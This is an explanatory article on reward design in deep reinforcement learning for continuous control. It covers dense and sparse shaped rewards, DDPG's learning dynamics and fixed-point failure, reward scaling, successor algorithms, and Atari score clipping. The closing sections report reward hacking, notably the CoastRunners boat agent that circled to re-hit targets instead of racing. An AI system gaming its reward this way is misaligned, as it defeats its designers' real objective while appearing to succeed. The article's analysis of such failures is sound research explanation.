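# Shaped rewards and game-score rewards in deep reinforcement learning for continuous control

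## Rewards, objectives and continuous control

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. After each action the agent receives a number, the reward, and over many attempts it shifts its behaviour towards whatever increases that reward. Deep reinforcement learning uses neural networks to choose the actions. Sometimes the reward is a result that exists anyway, such as a game's score, a win or a reached goal. In other cases an engineer writes a formula that gives small rewards for behaviour that looks like progress. The choice of reward affects how fast the agent learns and what it ends up doing.

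### A car and a robot arm

In continuous control, actions are real numbers instead of choices from a short list. A chess program picks one of a few dozen legal moves. A driver can hold the steering wheel at any angle and press the throttle and brake by any amount, so each action is three numbers. A robot arm with seven joints needs seven numbers at each time step, one torque (turning force) per joint.

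Allowing only a few settings per joint fails because the number of possible actions grows exponentially with the number of joints. In *Continuous Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues (2015) pointed out that three settings for each of seven joints give 3⁷ = 2,187 possible actions. Five settings would give 78,125. Their paper introduced DDPG, an algorithm whose network outputs real numbers directly.

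Most research on cars and robots takes place in simulation, and two simulators appear repeatedly. One is The Open Racing Car Simulator (TORCS), an open-source racing game with a physics engine that models traction, aerodynamics and fuel consumption. *Simulated Car Racing Championship* (Loiacono, Cardamone and Lanzi, 2013) documents a version for contests between driving programs. In this version, each time step, or tic, lasts about 20 milliseconds. At each tic, the program receives sensor readings and has 10 milliseconds to respond with steering, gas, brake and gear commands. If it doesn't respond in time, its last action stays in effect.

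MuJoCo, short for "multi-joint dynamics with contact", is a general physics engine that computes how jointed bodies move and what happens when they touch something. According to Google DeepMind's *Overview* of the software, the company made it free of charge in October 2021 and open source in May 2022.

### From state to return

The state is the information that describes the situation at one time step. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2018) used a typical state for a car in TORCS: the angle between the car and the track, the distance from the centre line (0 in the middle, 1 or −1 at the edges), the speed in three directions, and 19 range-finder readings of the distance to the track edge, up to 200 metres away. For an arm, the state is mainly joint angles and velocities, plus the position of the object to be grasped. In one MuJoCo task from Lillicrap and colleagues, a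 human-like arm picks up a block, and the state has 31 numbers and each action has 9.

A policy is the rule that turns a state into an action. Here it is a neural network, which is adjusted during learning. An episode is one attempt at the task, from a starting state until a termination condition is met, such as a finished lap, a crash, a fall or a time limit. In their TORCS experiments, Lillicrap and colleagues also stopped an episode if the car had made no progress along the track after 500 frames.

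Since a car has momentum, an action that looks good now can turn out badly a second later. The agent therefore does not aim for the largest immediate reward. It aims for the largest return, the sum of the rewards from the present step t to the end of the episode, with later rewards counting for less:

Rₜ = rₜ + γ·rₜ₊₁ + γ²·rₜ₊₂ + …

The symbol γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. Suppose a car is three steps from the end of an episode and a bend is coming up. If it stays on the throttle, it collects rewards of 5 and 3 and then slides off for 0. If it brakes, it collects 2, 4 and 6. With γ = 0.9 the returns are:

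- throttle: 5 + 0.9 × 3 + 0.81 × 0 = 7.7
- brake: 2 + 0.9 × 4 + 0.81 × 6 = 10.46

Braking gives the higher return. With γ = 0.5 instead, the same rewards give a return of 6.5 for the throttle and 5.5 for the brake, so the best policy is to slide off the road. The discount factor is therefore part of what the designer specifies, whether or not the designer thinks of it that way.

Lillicrap and colleagues used a discount factor of γ = 0.99, which weights a reward 100 steps ahead at 37% of its full value. A one-minute lap at 20 milliseconds per step is 3,000 steps long, and 0.99³⁰⁰⁰ is less than a trillionth. If the agent holds each action for three steps, as theirs did when it learned from images, the lap takes 1,000 decisions, and a reward at the finish line is weighted by about 0.00004 at the start. A reward that arrives only at the end of a long race therefore adds almost nothing to the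 discounted return at the start, even for an agent that can already win.

### What the designers want and what the agent receives

The task objective is what the designers want the agent to do. They judge success by a measure that isn't used in training, such as lap time, number of collisions, or the share of attempts in which a robot arm lifts a block. The training reward is the number the agent receives at each step and learns to accumulate. The learning algorithm uses only this reward, so if the reward and the objective diverge, the agent still learns to increase the reward, and a rising reward curve is not evidence that the agent is getting better at the task.

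Separating the training reward from the objective also makes it possible to test whether a shaped reward improves performance on the objective. *Intention-Conditioned Flow Occupancy Models* (2025) includes a small test of this on two simulated reaching tasks for a robot arm. With the original sparse reward, a standard baseline algorithm performed much worse than the paper's own method. The researchers retrained the baseline using the negative distance between the arm and its target as the reward, but still measured performance in the original environments. The gap became 3.6 times smaller. Distance to the target is a very good guide to success in these two tasks, so the result may not hold for other tasks.

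Simulators differ in how much of a training reward they supply. TORCS reports lap times and race positions, which measure the task objective well, but as *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* points out, it has no built-in reward, so the engineer has to write one. MuJoCo is a physics engine and keeps no score. Many commercial video games keep a running score for human players, and researchers can use that score unchanged as the agent's reward.

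### Density and closeness

People often confuse two properties of a training reward, density and closeness. Density is how often the reward distinguishes better behaviour from worse. Closeness is whether the policy that collects the most reward also does best on the task objective. A reward can have either property without the other.

Devidze (2024), in *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, makes a similar distinction between "informativeness", how much a reward speeds up learning, and "invariance", the requirement that a policy which is optimal under the new reward is also optimal under the original one. He rates a plain success-or-failure reward as invariant but uninformative, and rewards for hand-picked subgoals as informative but not invariant. These ratings are yes or no, though real rewards have both properties to varying degrees. Closeness to the task objective is a stricter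 test than invariance, which only compares a new reward with an old one. If the old reward was a game score that did not match the task objective, a perfectly invariant redesign will keep the same mismatch.

A dense reward is best defined as one that separates better from worse behaviour at most time steps, and a sparse reward as one that changes only at rare events. Counting how often the reward is nonzero would misclassify some sparse rewards. In the "sparse" setting of *Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent learning to bring a crystal into a target orientation receives −1 at every step and +100 on arrival. This reward is never zero, but until arrival it is the same whether or not the last move was in the right direction.

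Even a correct count of rewards would not measure a task's difficulty. *Zero-Incentive Dynamics* (Molinghen and Lenaerts, 2025) defines density as the share of possible state transitions that carry more than the base reward. In a small maze with 101 transitions, 3 of them rewarded, the researchers blocked up to four unrewarded ones. This raised the density slightly, from 3/101 to as much as 3/97, but an agent moving at random found the exit less often because the blocked transitions had been useful.

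In a second experiment, Molinghen and Lenaerts used a grid world where agents must get past lasers to reach an exit. They added a reward for each agent's first crossing of each laser and delayed it by zero to four steps. All five versions had the same reward density. Over 30 training runs, the agents learned better policies the sooner the reward followed the crossing. Agents in these grid worlds choose from a handful of discrete moves, so the results may not carry over to continuous controls such as steering angles and torques. Still, they suggest that engineers who add rewards should focus less on how many there are and more on whether each one comes right after the behaviour it is meant to encourage.

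### Four rewards for one race

Take a race against other cars in which the task objective is to finish first. Here are four candidate training rewards:

| Training reward | Density | Closeness to the task objective |
|---|---|---|
| Points for targets hit along the route | Fairly dense if targets are common | Poor if targets can be hit again and again |
| 1 for crossing the line first, otherwise 0 | Sparse | Exact |
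| Speed along the track | Dense | Good, with gaps |
| Weighted sum of speed, centring and smoothness | Dense | Depends on the weights |

A game-score reward, such as points for hitting targets, gives the agent plenty to learn from, but if the targets reappear, an agent that never finishes the race may get the highest score. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) reported this outcome in the boat-racing game CoastRunners. More training would not have helped, since the agent was already good at earning points.

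A reward of 1 for the winner has no such loophole, but it is hard to learn from. An untrained network will probably leave the track at the first bend and receive 0. It would also receive 0 if it reached the fifth bend and then lost, so the reward doesn't reflect the improvement. Once the car wins a race, the learning algorithm has to divide the credit among thousands of steering and braking decisions, most of which had little to do with the win.

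How much this matters in practice varies a lot. In the crystal experiment, training with the sparse reward was slower, but over five runs it reached the same final performance as training with the dense one. *Refined Policy Distillation* (2025) tested PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, on six simulated manipulation tasks with a reward of 1 for success, −1 for failure and 0 otherwise. PPO failed completely on most of them, including some that it could learn with a dense reward. A sparse reward probably only slows learning when the agent sometimes reaches the goal by luck, but prevents it when the agent never does, because the agent then has no successes to learn from.

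Lillicrap and colleagues rewarded their TORCS driver mainly for its speed along the track, with a penalty of −1 for collisions. This reward is informative at every step, but how well it matches the objective depends partly on when the episode ends. Speed added up over time is distance, so in an episode of fixed length, leaving discounting aside, the car that gets furthest earns the highest total. If the episode instead ends at the finish line, every car that gets there has covered the same distance and earned the same undiscounted total, whether it took one minute or three, and only the discount factor favours the faster car. The reward also ignores the other cars, so a driver gains nothing by holding a rival behind it on the last corner, even if that would win the race.

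The weighted sum is the typical hand-designed reward:

reward = speed − w × (distance from the centre line) − u × (change in steering)

The two subtracted terms are meant to make learning easier. A car loses reward for jerking the wheel or drifting from the centre, well before it leaves the road. But the fastest way through a bend usually runs from one edge of the track to the other. Suppose, for illustration, that a car can take a stretch at 50 metres per second along the edge, where the distance counts as 1, or at 46 down the middle. With w = 2, the edge earns 48 against 46, so the agent learns the racing line. If w is 10, the edge earns only 40 and the agent learns the slower line, even though the reward is just as dense. The designer has to choose w, but the right value depends on speeds that the car has not yet learned to reach.

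A game score is not always more faithful to the intended goal than a hand-written formula. The worst match in the table is the game score from the CoastRunners race. The two categories can also overlap. Google DeepMind (2020) describes the CoastRunners targets as a shaping reward, meaning an extra reward on the way to the real goal, although no engineer added them to help the agent. A reward's quality depends on where its optimum lies and how much the agent can learn on the way there.

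### When guidance helps and what it costs

If hand-written guidance helps an agent, the agent should do better on the task objective, for example by driving faster laps or lifting more blocks, or reach the same result after less training. The guidance may also change which behaviour is optimal, as with the car that hugs the centre line. In the extreme case, called reward hacking, the agent gains a high training reward through behaviour that does badly on the task objective. Writing the guidance also takes labour and knowledge of the task from the engineer. Potential-based shaping, a particular way of constructing the added reward terms, keeps the best policies unchanged, though Devidze, and also Molinghen and Lenaerts, note that it requires a good deal of knowledge about the task.

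Researchers have not settled on either sparse or dense rewards. *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (2026) cites many recent robotics papers that use only sparse success signals for training, and others that use denser rewards, either written by hand or learned from videos and robot demonstrations.

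## How DDPG learns from a reward signal

How much an agent can learn from a reward depends partly on its learning algorithm. Deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG) uses the reward at only one point in its calculation. This makes it fairly easy to follow how a reward changes the agent's behaviour, and why the agent learns nothing useful from a reward that is always zero.

### The actor and the critic

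DDPG builds on DQN, an earlier algorithm that learned to play Atari games. DQN predicts the return of each available action and picks the one with the highest prediction. When actions are real numbers, there are infinitely many of them, and Lillicrap and colleagues considered it too slow to search for the best one at every time step. DDPG therefore trains a second network to produce the action directly.

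The actor, written μ(s), is the network that chooses actions. It is deterministic, meaning that it always gives the same action for the same state. The critic, written Q(s, a), is the network that estimates the return if the agent takes action a in state s and follows the actor from then on. Lillicrap and colleagues chose starting weights that make both outputs close to zero, so before training the actor applies almost no control and the critic predicts a return of about zero for every state and action.

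DDPG also keeps a copy of each network, μ′ and Q′. These copies, the target networks, follow the originals slowly.

### One step of training

At each time step, the algorithm does the following:

1. The agent takes the action a = μ(s) + noise, receives a reward r and arrives in a new state s′.
2. It stores the transition (s, a, r, s′) in a replay buffer, which holds the latest million transitions.
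3. It draws 64 transitions at random from the buffer.
4. For each of them it calculates a target for the critic, y = r + γQ′(s′, μ′(s′)). This is the reward plus the discounted return that the target networks predict from the next state. If the transition ended the episode, the target is just r.
5. It adjusts the critic to reduce the average of (y − Q(s, a))², the squared gap between target and prediction.
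6. It adjusts the actor's weights θ in the direction given by the average of ∂Q(s, a)/∂a × ∂μ(s)/∂θ, with a set to μ(s). The first factor is the critic's slope, or how much the predicted return would change if the action were slightly larger. The second is how much each weight affects the action.
7. It moves each target network a small part of the way towards its original: θ′ ← τθ + (1 − τ)θ′, with τ = 0.001.

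Only step 4 uses the reward. The actor's update uses only the critic's slope, so a reward can improve the agent's behaviour only by first changing the critic's shape.

The noise in step 1 makes the agent try actions that the actor would not choose. Lillicrap and colleagues used an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process, in which each noise value stays close to the previous one while drifting back towards zero. With their settings (0.15 for the pull towards zero and 0.2 for the size of the random changes) and a time step of 1, the noise keeps 85% of its previous value at each step. Cars and limbs have momentum, so noise that pushed the steering left at one step and right at the next would mostly cancel out. Correlated noise turns the car for long enough to show where the turn leads.

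The target networks make learning more stable but also slow it down. Without them, each change to the critic would also change the targets it is trained to match, and Lillicrap and colleagues found that learning then went very badly in many tasks. If an original network stopped changing, its copy would need about 1,000 updates to close 63% of the gap between them. A reward at the end of an episode first raises the prediction for the last transition, then for the one before it, and so on, and the slow copies delay every stage.

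### An update with a dense reward

Suppose, for illustration, that a car's reward is its speed along the track and that the agent controls only the throttle, from −1 (full brake) to 1. On a straight, the actor outputs 0.2. The buffer contains two transitions from almost the same state, one where the noise lowered the throttle and one where it raised it:

| Throttle | Reward | Predicted return from the next state | Target y |
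|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4 | 39.8 | 4 + 0.99 × 39.8 = 43.4 |
| 0.3 | 5 | 40.0 | 5 + 0.99 × 40.0 = 44.6 |

If the critic predicts 42 for both, its squared errors are about 2 and 6.8. One update reduces these errors slightly, and after many updates the predictions approach 43.4 and 44.6. The critic's prediction then rises by 1.2 when the throttle rises by 0.2, a slope of 6. Step 6 multiplies this slope by each weight's effect on the throttle, so the actor's output in this state rises a little above 0.2, an improvement made before the car has finished a lap or won a race.

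The actor learns to brake before a bend because the target includes the predicted return from the next state. Before a bend, a throttle of 0.3 might lead to a next state with a predicted return of only 38. Its target would be 5 + 0.99 × 38 = 42.6, less than the 43.4 for the gentler throttle, so the slope would be negative and the actor would learn to slow down.

### An update when every reward is zero

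Suppose the same car receives 1 for winning and 0 otherwise, and has never won. Every reward in the buffer is 0, so every target is 0.99 times a prediction from the target critic, which starts near zero. The targets for throttles of 0.1 and 0.3 are both about 0, so the critic learns to predict 0 for both. Its slope is then 0, and so is the actor's update. If the agent instead receives a penalty of −1 at every step and never reaches the goal, the critic's predictions fall towards −100 for all actions, so the slope and the update are still 0.

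In practice, the critic's random starting weights give it small slopes at first that have nothing to do with the task, and the actor follows them. Matheron, Perrin and Sigaud (2019), in *The Problem with DDPG*, trained DDPG's two networks in a simple environment without rewards. In all ten runs, the actor's output quickly moved to one end of its range and stayed there. Adam, the optimiser that Lillicrap and colleagues used, probably contributes to this. It scales each weight's step by the size of that weight's recent gradients, so even tiny slopes can produce steps of normal size. An agent without rewards may therefore end up worse than it started, for example by always turning the wheel fully to one side.

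Lillicrap and colleagues tested DDPG on physics tasks and a racing task, all of which gave feedback at every step. Their good results on more than 20 tasks are therefore little evidence of how DDPG handles sparse rewards.

### Getting stuck after finding the reward

Matheron and colleagues showed that the problem can persist even after the agent finds a reward, using a very simple control problem. The agent starts at position 0 on a line and moves up to 0.1 left or right at each step. If it moves to the left of 0, it receives a reward of 1 and the episode ends, so any step to the left from the start solves the task. Otherwise it receives 0, and the episode ends after 50 steps.

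DDPG with Ornstein-Uhlenbeck noise succeeded in only 94% of runs, partly because the noise restarts from zero in each episode, so the first few actions get very little of it. The researchers then replaced the actor's choice with a random action 10% of the time, which gives every episode at least a 5% chance of success on its first step. Across 10,000 runs, about 1% still failed after 100,000 training steps.

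In all the failed runs, the actor had learned to move right by the full 0.1 from every position, even though the agent kept finding the reward by accident. The training after each failed episode included about six rewarded transitions on average, so lack of exploration did not cause the failures.

The failed runs had settled at a fixed point, a pair of networks that further training leaves unchanged. The actor always outputs 0.1, and the critic predicts 1 for any action that reaches the reward immediately and 0 for everything else. An agent at position 0.15 that moves left by 0.1 arrives at 0.05, where another full step left would earn the reward. But step 4 evaluates the next state using the actor's action, which is to move right, so the target is 0 + 0.99 × 0 = 0. For a transition that earns the reward, the target is 1. The critic already predicts both targets, so training doesn't change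 it.

The actor can't improve either. Its update uses the critic's slope at the actor's current action, 0.1, where the critic is flat. The critic rises to 1 only for moves to the left, which doesn't affect its slope at 0.1. The critic is correct about the current actor, since an agent that always moves right from 0.05 will never earn anything.

Better data doesn't help, because this argument holds for any transition in the buffer. Matheron and colleagues tested this by letting the optimal policy collect all the data after 20,000 steps, and runs that were already stuck stayed stuck. The timing of the first reward mattered much more. Training always succeeded if the agent found a reward within 50 steps, as it did in 63% of runs, but the success rate fell to 87% if it had found none within 1,600 steps, because the actor had usually drifted to one end of its range by then. Demonstrations and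 hindsight relabelling both add rewarded transitions to the buffer, but they would probably have to do so before this drift to help DDPG here.

Matheron and colleagues proved that the same flatness occurs in any deterministic environment that gives rewards only at the end of an episode. The return is then the final reward multiplied by γᴺ, where N is the number of steps still to go. Because N is a whole number, a slightly different action usually leaves both N and the return unchanged. With random dynamics, a slightly different action could change the probability of reaching the goal, so the average return need not be flat.

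The proof assumes a critic that can represent sudden jumps, but a neural network smooths them into slopes, which an actor can climb if it is close enough. This probably explains why only 1% of runs failed even though the actor drifted the wrong way in half of them. DDPG is therefore likelier to learn from sparse rewards than the proof alone implies. But smoothing can also leave a dip in the critic's output between the actor's current action and the rewarded ones, so the slope points away from the reward.

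### Ways out of the fixed point

Matheron and colleagues discuss three kinds of remedy, one of which is to make the reward dense by adding shaping terms or extra learning tasks, so that the critic no longer has to fit a flat function. They did not test this, and they warn that changing the reward can mislead the agent or change which policy is best.

Another fix is to replace the actor's update. One tested version of DDPG samples 100 actions and moves the actor towards the one with the highest predicted return. In the line problem, about half the samples from position 0 are moves to the left, so the search finds the reward however far the actor has drifted, and the success rate quickly reached 100%. This search becomes impractical with many joints, since 100 random samples cover very little of a seven-dimensional space. An option that takes less computation is to move the actor towards any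 stored action that turned out better than the critic predicted.

The remaining option is to change the critic's target so it no longer depends on the actor's single preferred action. For example, the target could use the best of several sampled actions in the next state. At position 0.05, those samples would include a move to the left, so the target for reaching 0.05 would be 0.99 instead of 0, and information about the reward would spread to earlier positions.

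It's less clear how often the fixed point occurs in realistic tasks. The researchers also tested a simulated running robot, HalfCheetah, that received a reward only when its speed exceeded a threshold. Over six runs, the sampling version did better than DDPG. They then let a well-trained policy collect every twentieth episode, so that the buffer always contained good behaviour. DDPG improved a great deal but still did not fully solve the task, while the sampling version performed as before. They conclude that the actor's update is DDPG's main weakness. However, DDPG's large improvement suggests that a shortage of good data also contributed, and they acknowledge that the effects of the fixed point are hard to separate from DDPG's other known failures in complex tasks.

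### Why the size of rewards matters

Multiplying all rewards by the same positive number leaves the best policy unchanged, because every return grows or shrinks in proportion. It still affects learning, because the critic has to predict the size of the returns. With γ = 0.99, a steady reward of 0.5 per step gives a return of about 50, and a steady reward of 50 gives about 5,000. A critic whose outputs start near zero must change them much more in the second case, and its initial squared errors are about 10,000 times larger.

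Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, tested this by multiplying DDPG's rewards by different constants on HalfCheetah and on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, running each setting five times. On HalfCheetah, DDPG failed to learn with multipliers below 0.01. The other results were inconsistent, and the best multiplier depended on the task and on whether they used layer normalisation, which keeps the values inside a network in a similar range. Multipliers of 1 and 10 often worked well.

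Several earlier papers had recommended multiplying rewards by 0.1. *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control* (2017) found that DDPG earned much higher returns on HalfCheetah with unscaled rewards. The two papers share three authors, so this isn't fully independent confirmation. Still, the disagreement suggests that a multiplier that works well in one implementation may not work in another.

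Henderson and colleagues do not explain in detail why very small rewards fail. One likely reason is weight decay, a penalty that pulls the critic's weights towards zero. Multiplying the rewards by 0.01 makes the squared errors 10,000 times smaller but does not change the penalty. A critic whose output is nearly constant then has a low training loss even though, like a critic that has never seen a reward, it gives the actor almost no direction.

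Large rewards cause a different problem, particularly when they are rare. Zhang, Wang and Gao (2026), in *Sufficiency of Zeroth-Order Reward Shaping for Policy Gradient in Stabilization Control*, trained PPO, another actor-critic algorithm, on tasks in which a robot must reach a target pose and hold it. They subtracted the squared speed of the joints from the reward, either in full or capped at 4. The table gives results from one training run per setting for a two-link pendulum (Pendubot) and a seven-joint arm (Franka):

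| Task | Speed penalty | Average time holding the target | Critic's mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendubot | None | 6.87 s | 320 |
| Pendubot | Uncapped | 0.018 s | 26,500,000 |
| Pendubot | Capped | 5.72 s | 1,040 |
| Franka | None | 14.58 s | 0.5 |
| Franka | Uncapped | 0.008 s | 1,090 |
| Franka | Capped | 9.46 s | 149 |

A few very fast movements produced enormous penalties, and because the critic minimises squared errors, these samples dominated its training. Capping the penalty restored much of the performance across five runs per setting. But unlike a multiplier on the whole reward, a heavy speed penalty can change which policy is best, for instance if staying still gives a higher return than swinging up. The experiment does not separate this effect from the effect of extreme values on the critic's training.

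### TD3, SAC and PPO

Three later algorithms address different weaknesses of DDPG. TD3, or twin delayed DDPG, corrects the critic's tendency to predict returns that are too high. Any critic makes errors, and the actor moves towards actions with high predictions, even when those predictions are high only by mistake. *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (2018) introduced TD3, which trains two critics and uses the lower of their predictions in the target. TD3 also adds a little noise to the next action when it calculates the target, and updates the actor less often than the critics. In *High-speed Autonomous Racing using Trajectory-aided Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), for example, Evans, Engelbrecht and Jordaan updated the actor after every second critic update. But Matheron and colleagues conclude that TD3 can get stuck in the same way as DDPG, because the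 actor still follows the critic's slope at its own action.

The actor in soft actor-critic (SAC) outputs a probability distribution over actions and samples from it. The agent maximises its return plus a bonus, αH, where H (entropy) measures how random the policy is and α (the temperature) sets the bonus's weight. *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains that SAC can therefore explore by sampling from its own policy, without added noise. Sampling also lets the actor learn from the critic's slope at many points instead of one. In the line problem of Matheron and colleagues, SAC quickly reached 100% success. When all rewards are zero, only the bonus remains, and it favours a broad spread of actions over a drift to one extreme.

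SAC is still sensitive to the size of rewards. It weighs the bonus against the reward, so multiplying all rewards by 10 has the same effect on the best policy as dividing α by 10. *Soft Actor-Critic* (2018), which introduced the algorithm, reported that the policy became almost uniformly random when rewards were very small, and that the reward scale was the only setting that needed tuning for each task. A later version adjusts α automatically to keep the randomness above a chosen level, as *SACn* (2025) describes. This removes much of the manual tuning, but the critics still have to predict returns whose size depends on the size of the rewards.

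PPO, or proximal policy optimization, uses a critic that predicts the return from a state, regardless of the action, and does not use the critic's slope. The algorithm runs the current policy for a while, then compares the return after each action with the critic's prediction. If the return was higher, PPO makes that action more likely, and if it was lower, less likely. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) limits the size of each change by removing any gain from moving an action's probability too far from its old value. With the common limit of 20%, raising a probability density of 0.4 above 0.48 brings no further gain.

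A rewarded action therefore changes PPO's policy directly, even if the critic is flat. But *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) explains that each PPO iteration uses only data from the current policy. A rare success thus contributes to only one round of updates, whereas DDPG can reuse it for as long as it stays in the buffer. If no attempt succeeds, PPO also has nothing to learn from, which is consistent with its failure on most of the sparse manipulation tasks described earlier.

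Which algorithm performs better can depend on the task. In experiments by Henderson and colleagues, DDPG averaged a return of 5,037 on HalfCheetah and PPO averaged 3,043, but the uncertainty ranges overlapped, with only five runs each. On Hopper, where a fall ends the episode, PPO averaged 2,715 and DDPG 1,632. Henderson and colleagues suggest that DDPG's exploration noise can cause sudden falls in unstable tasks, making returns hard for the critic to predict.

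All three successors still appear in recent continuous-control work. Zhang and colleagues used PPO for their robots in September 2026. *HypEMBER* (2026) uses TD3 as part of a method for learning to control dynamical systems, and *SACn* extends SAC with targets that include several steps of actual rewards. These examples don't establish which algorithm is most common.

The choice of reward still affects how researchers configure these newer algorithms. *A Unified Dynamics Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Classical Control* (2026) trained an underwater robot to follow a pipeline using SAC, with a bonus for completing the route. The researchers lowered γ from 0.99 to 0.95 to shorten the agent's planning horizon relative to that bonus. At 0.95, a reward 100 steps ahead counts for 0.6% of its value. They also set a minimum temperature so that the policy always kept some randomness.

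## Game scores used as rewards

Most of the evidence on how agents learn from game scores comes from Atari games, but the best-known failure occurred in CoastRunners, a boat-racing game.

### Why researchers use game scores

The main advantage of using a game's score as the reward is that the score comes with the game. Someone training agents on 50 games would otherwise have to write and test 50 reward formulas. Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012) introduced the Arcade Learning Environment, which connects learning algorithms to games for the Atari 2600, a console from 1977, so that researchers can run one algorithm on dozens of games.

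Software can read an Atari game's score from the console's memory, but scores in other games can be harder to extract. OpenAI's *Universe* (2016) introduced a platform for agents to play ordinary computer games using the screen, keyboard and mouse. Its first release included 1,000 Flash games, but only 100 had reward functions. Flash games store their scores in so many different ways that OpenAI trained a neural network to read the score from the screen. OpenAI's *Retro Contest* (2018) reported that the company had not got good results from Universe, partly because detecting a game's state from the screen was often unreliable.

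Scores also allow a comparison with people. Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions* gives the usual formula for Atari:

normalised score = 100 × (agent − random play) / (human − random play)

If random play earns 200 points, a professional games tester 1,200 and the agent 1,400, the agent's normalised score is 120%. Normalising scores this way puts games with very different scores on one scale, but it assumes that the person and the agent are both trying to score points.

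Finally, the engineer can't tune a game's score to make the agent look better. Someone who writes both the agent and its reward may adjust the reward until the results look good, perhaps without meaning to, so Bellemare and colleagues wanted games made by an independent party.

Researchers still make other choices that affect the results. Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, notes that some software libraries end an Atari episode when the player loses a life, while others wait until the game is over. In his tests, this setting had a large effect on performance, and the ranking of two well-known algorithms could change depending on which games he included.

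### Points, wins and lap times

The most common kind of score gives points for events, such as hitting a target, eating a pellet or shooting an enemy. These points are informative if a beginner triggers some of the events by accident and skilled players trigger more. According to *Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks* (2023), some Atari games give a reward at every step, while others require complex behaviour before the player earns anything.

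Distance travelled is another kind of score, and usually a dense one. In a bachelor's thesis, *Exploring algorithmic approaches to best the game Hill Climb Racing*, Zheng (2024) trained PPO agents in a copy of the game, in which a car drives over hills and the score is the distance covered. The best agent was rewarded for wheel speed instead of distance, and averaged 773 points out of a possible 1,000. This is one small project, but it shows that the reward that produces the highest score need not be the score itself.

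A win or a final placing is much less frequent. A placing is somewhat more informative than a win because it reflects smaller improvements, such as moving from ninth to eighth. But it still arrives only once per race, and researchers who trained an agent on a rally game rejected the game's score as too sparse. A point for each car overtaken would provide feedback during the race, but the agent could earn more by letting rivals through and overtaking them again, unless the game also deducted a point for each car that passed it.

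Lap time is a good measure of driving but an awkward reward. If the agent receives minus its lap time at the finish and nothing before, a car that parks gets 0, which is better than any completed lap. A reward of −1 per step fixes this because a parked car keeps losing points. But if a crash ends the episode, a car that crashes after 50 steps loses only 50 points, while one that completes a 3,000-step lap loses 3,000. The reward is also sparse, like the −1 per step in the crystal experiment.

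### Clipped scores in Atari games

High scores in Atari games range from 10 in Surround to 89 million in Video Pinball. The size of rewards affects learning, so researchers who want to use the same settings for every game have to bring the rewards into a similar range.

Mnih et al. (2013) introduced DQN in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* and trained it on seven Atari games. The reward at each step was 1 if the game score rose, −1 if it fell and 0 if it stayed the same. Later papers call this reward clipping. It limited the size of the network's errors, which made it easier to use the same learning rate for every game. They clipped rewards only during training and measured performance by the actual game score. DQN beat previous algorithms on six of the games and an expert human player on three.

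They also warned that the agent could no longer distinguish large rewards from small ones. Unlike multiplying all rewards by a constant, clipping can therefore change which policy is best. In Ms. Pac-Man, a single ghost can be worth 1,600 points, far more than a pellet, but after clipping each is worth 1. If an agent has time to eat either one ghost or two pellets, it earns more clipped reward from the pellets.

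van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016), in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, describe this as optimising how often rewards occur instead of their sum. In Pong this makes no difference, because no reward there is larger than 1 or smaller than −1. To see what clipping did in other games, they replaced it with Pop-Art, a method that learns the typical size of the network's targets and rescales them. The agent then trains on the real scores without the very large updates that clipping was meant to prevent.

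The agent with Pop-Art did at least as well as the clipped agent on 32 of 57 games. The median difference in normalised score was only 0.4 percentage points, but scores on individual games changed a great deal. In Ms. Pac-Man, the clipped agent did not favour ghosts over pellets, while the Pop-Art agent chased ghosts and scored higher.

In Time Pilot, training on the real rewards led to a lower score than training on clipped rewards. The agent with Pop-Art learned to shoot the mothership quickly, which earned many points and took it to the next level. The agent trained on clipped rewards ignored the mothership and shot at anything that moved, a safer strategy that earned more in the long run. Van Hasselt and colleagues suggest that discounting was one reason. With γ = 0.99, rewards more than about a dozen seconds ahead had little effect on either agent's learning, so the lower score later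 in the game did little to steer the agent with Pop-Art away from its strategy.

Clipping therefore makes the reward depend on an engineer's judgement, which using the game score was meant to avoid. It works well on Atari because, in many games, scoring often is a good way to reach a high total. *Optimistic Policy Regularization* (2026) still clips Atari rewards to −1, 0 or 1 during training and reports the unclipped scores.

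Rewards can be clipped in continuous control as well as in joystick games. If an engineer clipped the rewards for a DDPG agent that drives a car, the critic would learn to predict the return computed from the clipped rewards. If the reward were the car's speed in metres per second, the clipped reward would be 1 at any speed above 1, and the agent would have no reason to go faster except to reach some later reward sooner.

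### The CoastRunners boat race

Even an unclipped score can reward the wrong behaviour. In December 2016, OpenAI described an agent it had trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners using Universe. Players score by hitting targets laid out along the route. The game doesn't directly reward progress around the course, although most people think the aim is to finish the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats.

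The researchers assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing the race, so they included CoastRunners in an internal benchmark for racing games. The assumption was reasonable because a player who follows the course passes the targets along the way. For someone trying to finish, a higher score probably goes with better racing.

The agent instead scored by turning in a large circle in an isolated lagoon and knocking over three targets, timing its circles to hit them again just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. Even so, it scored higher than is possible by completing the course normally, and on average about 20% higher than human players.

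This result shows the limits of comparing an agent's score with human scores. If random play earned nothing, the agent's normalised score would be 120%, and anyone who saw only that number would conclude that it raced better than people. The human players were probably trying to finish the race as well as score points, but the agent's reward gave it no incentive to finish.

In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) call these points a shaping reward. The term fits as well as "game score" does, because game designers place points to guide players, for example to show them the route or keep them interested until the finish. A person following this guidance still wants to finish, but if the points are the whole reward, an agent gets no separate reward for finishing.

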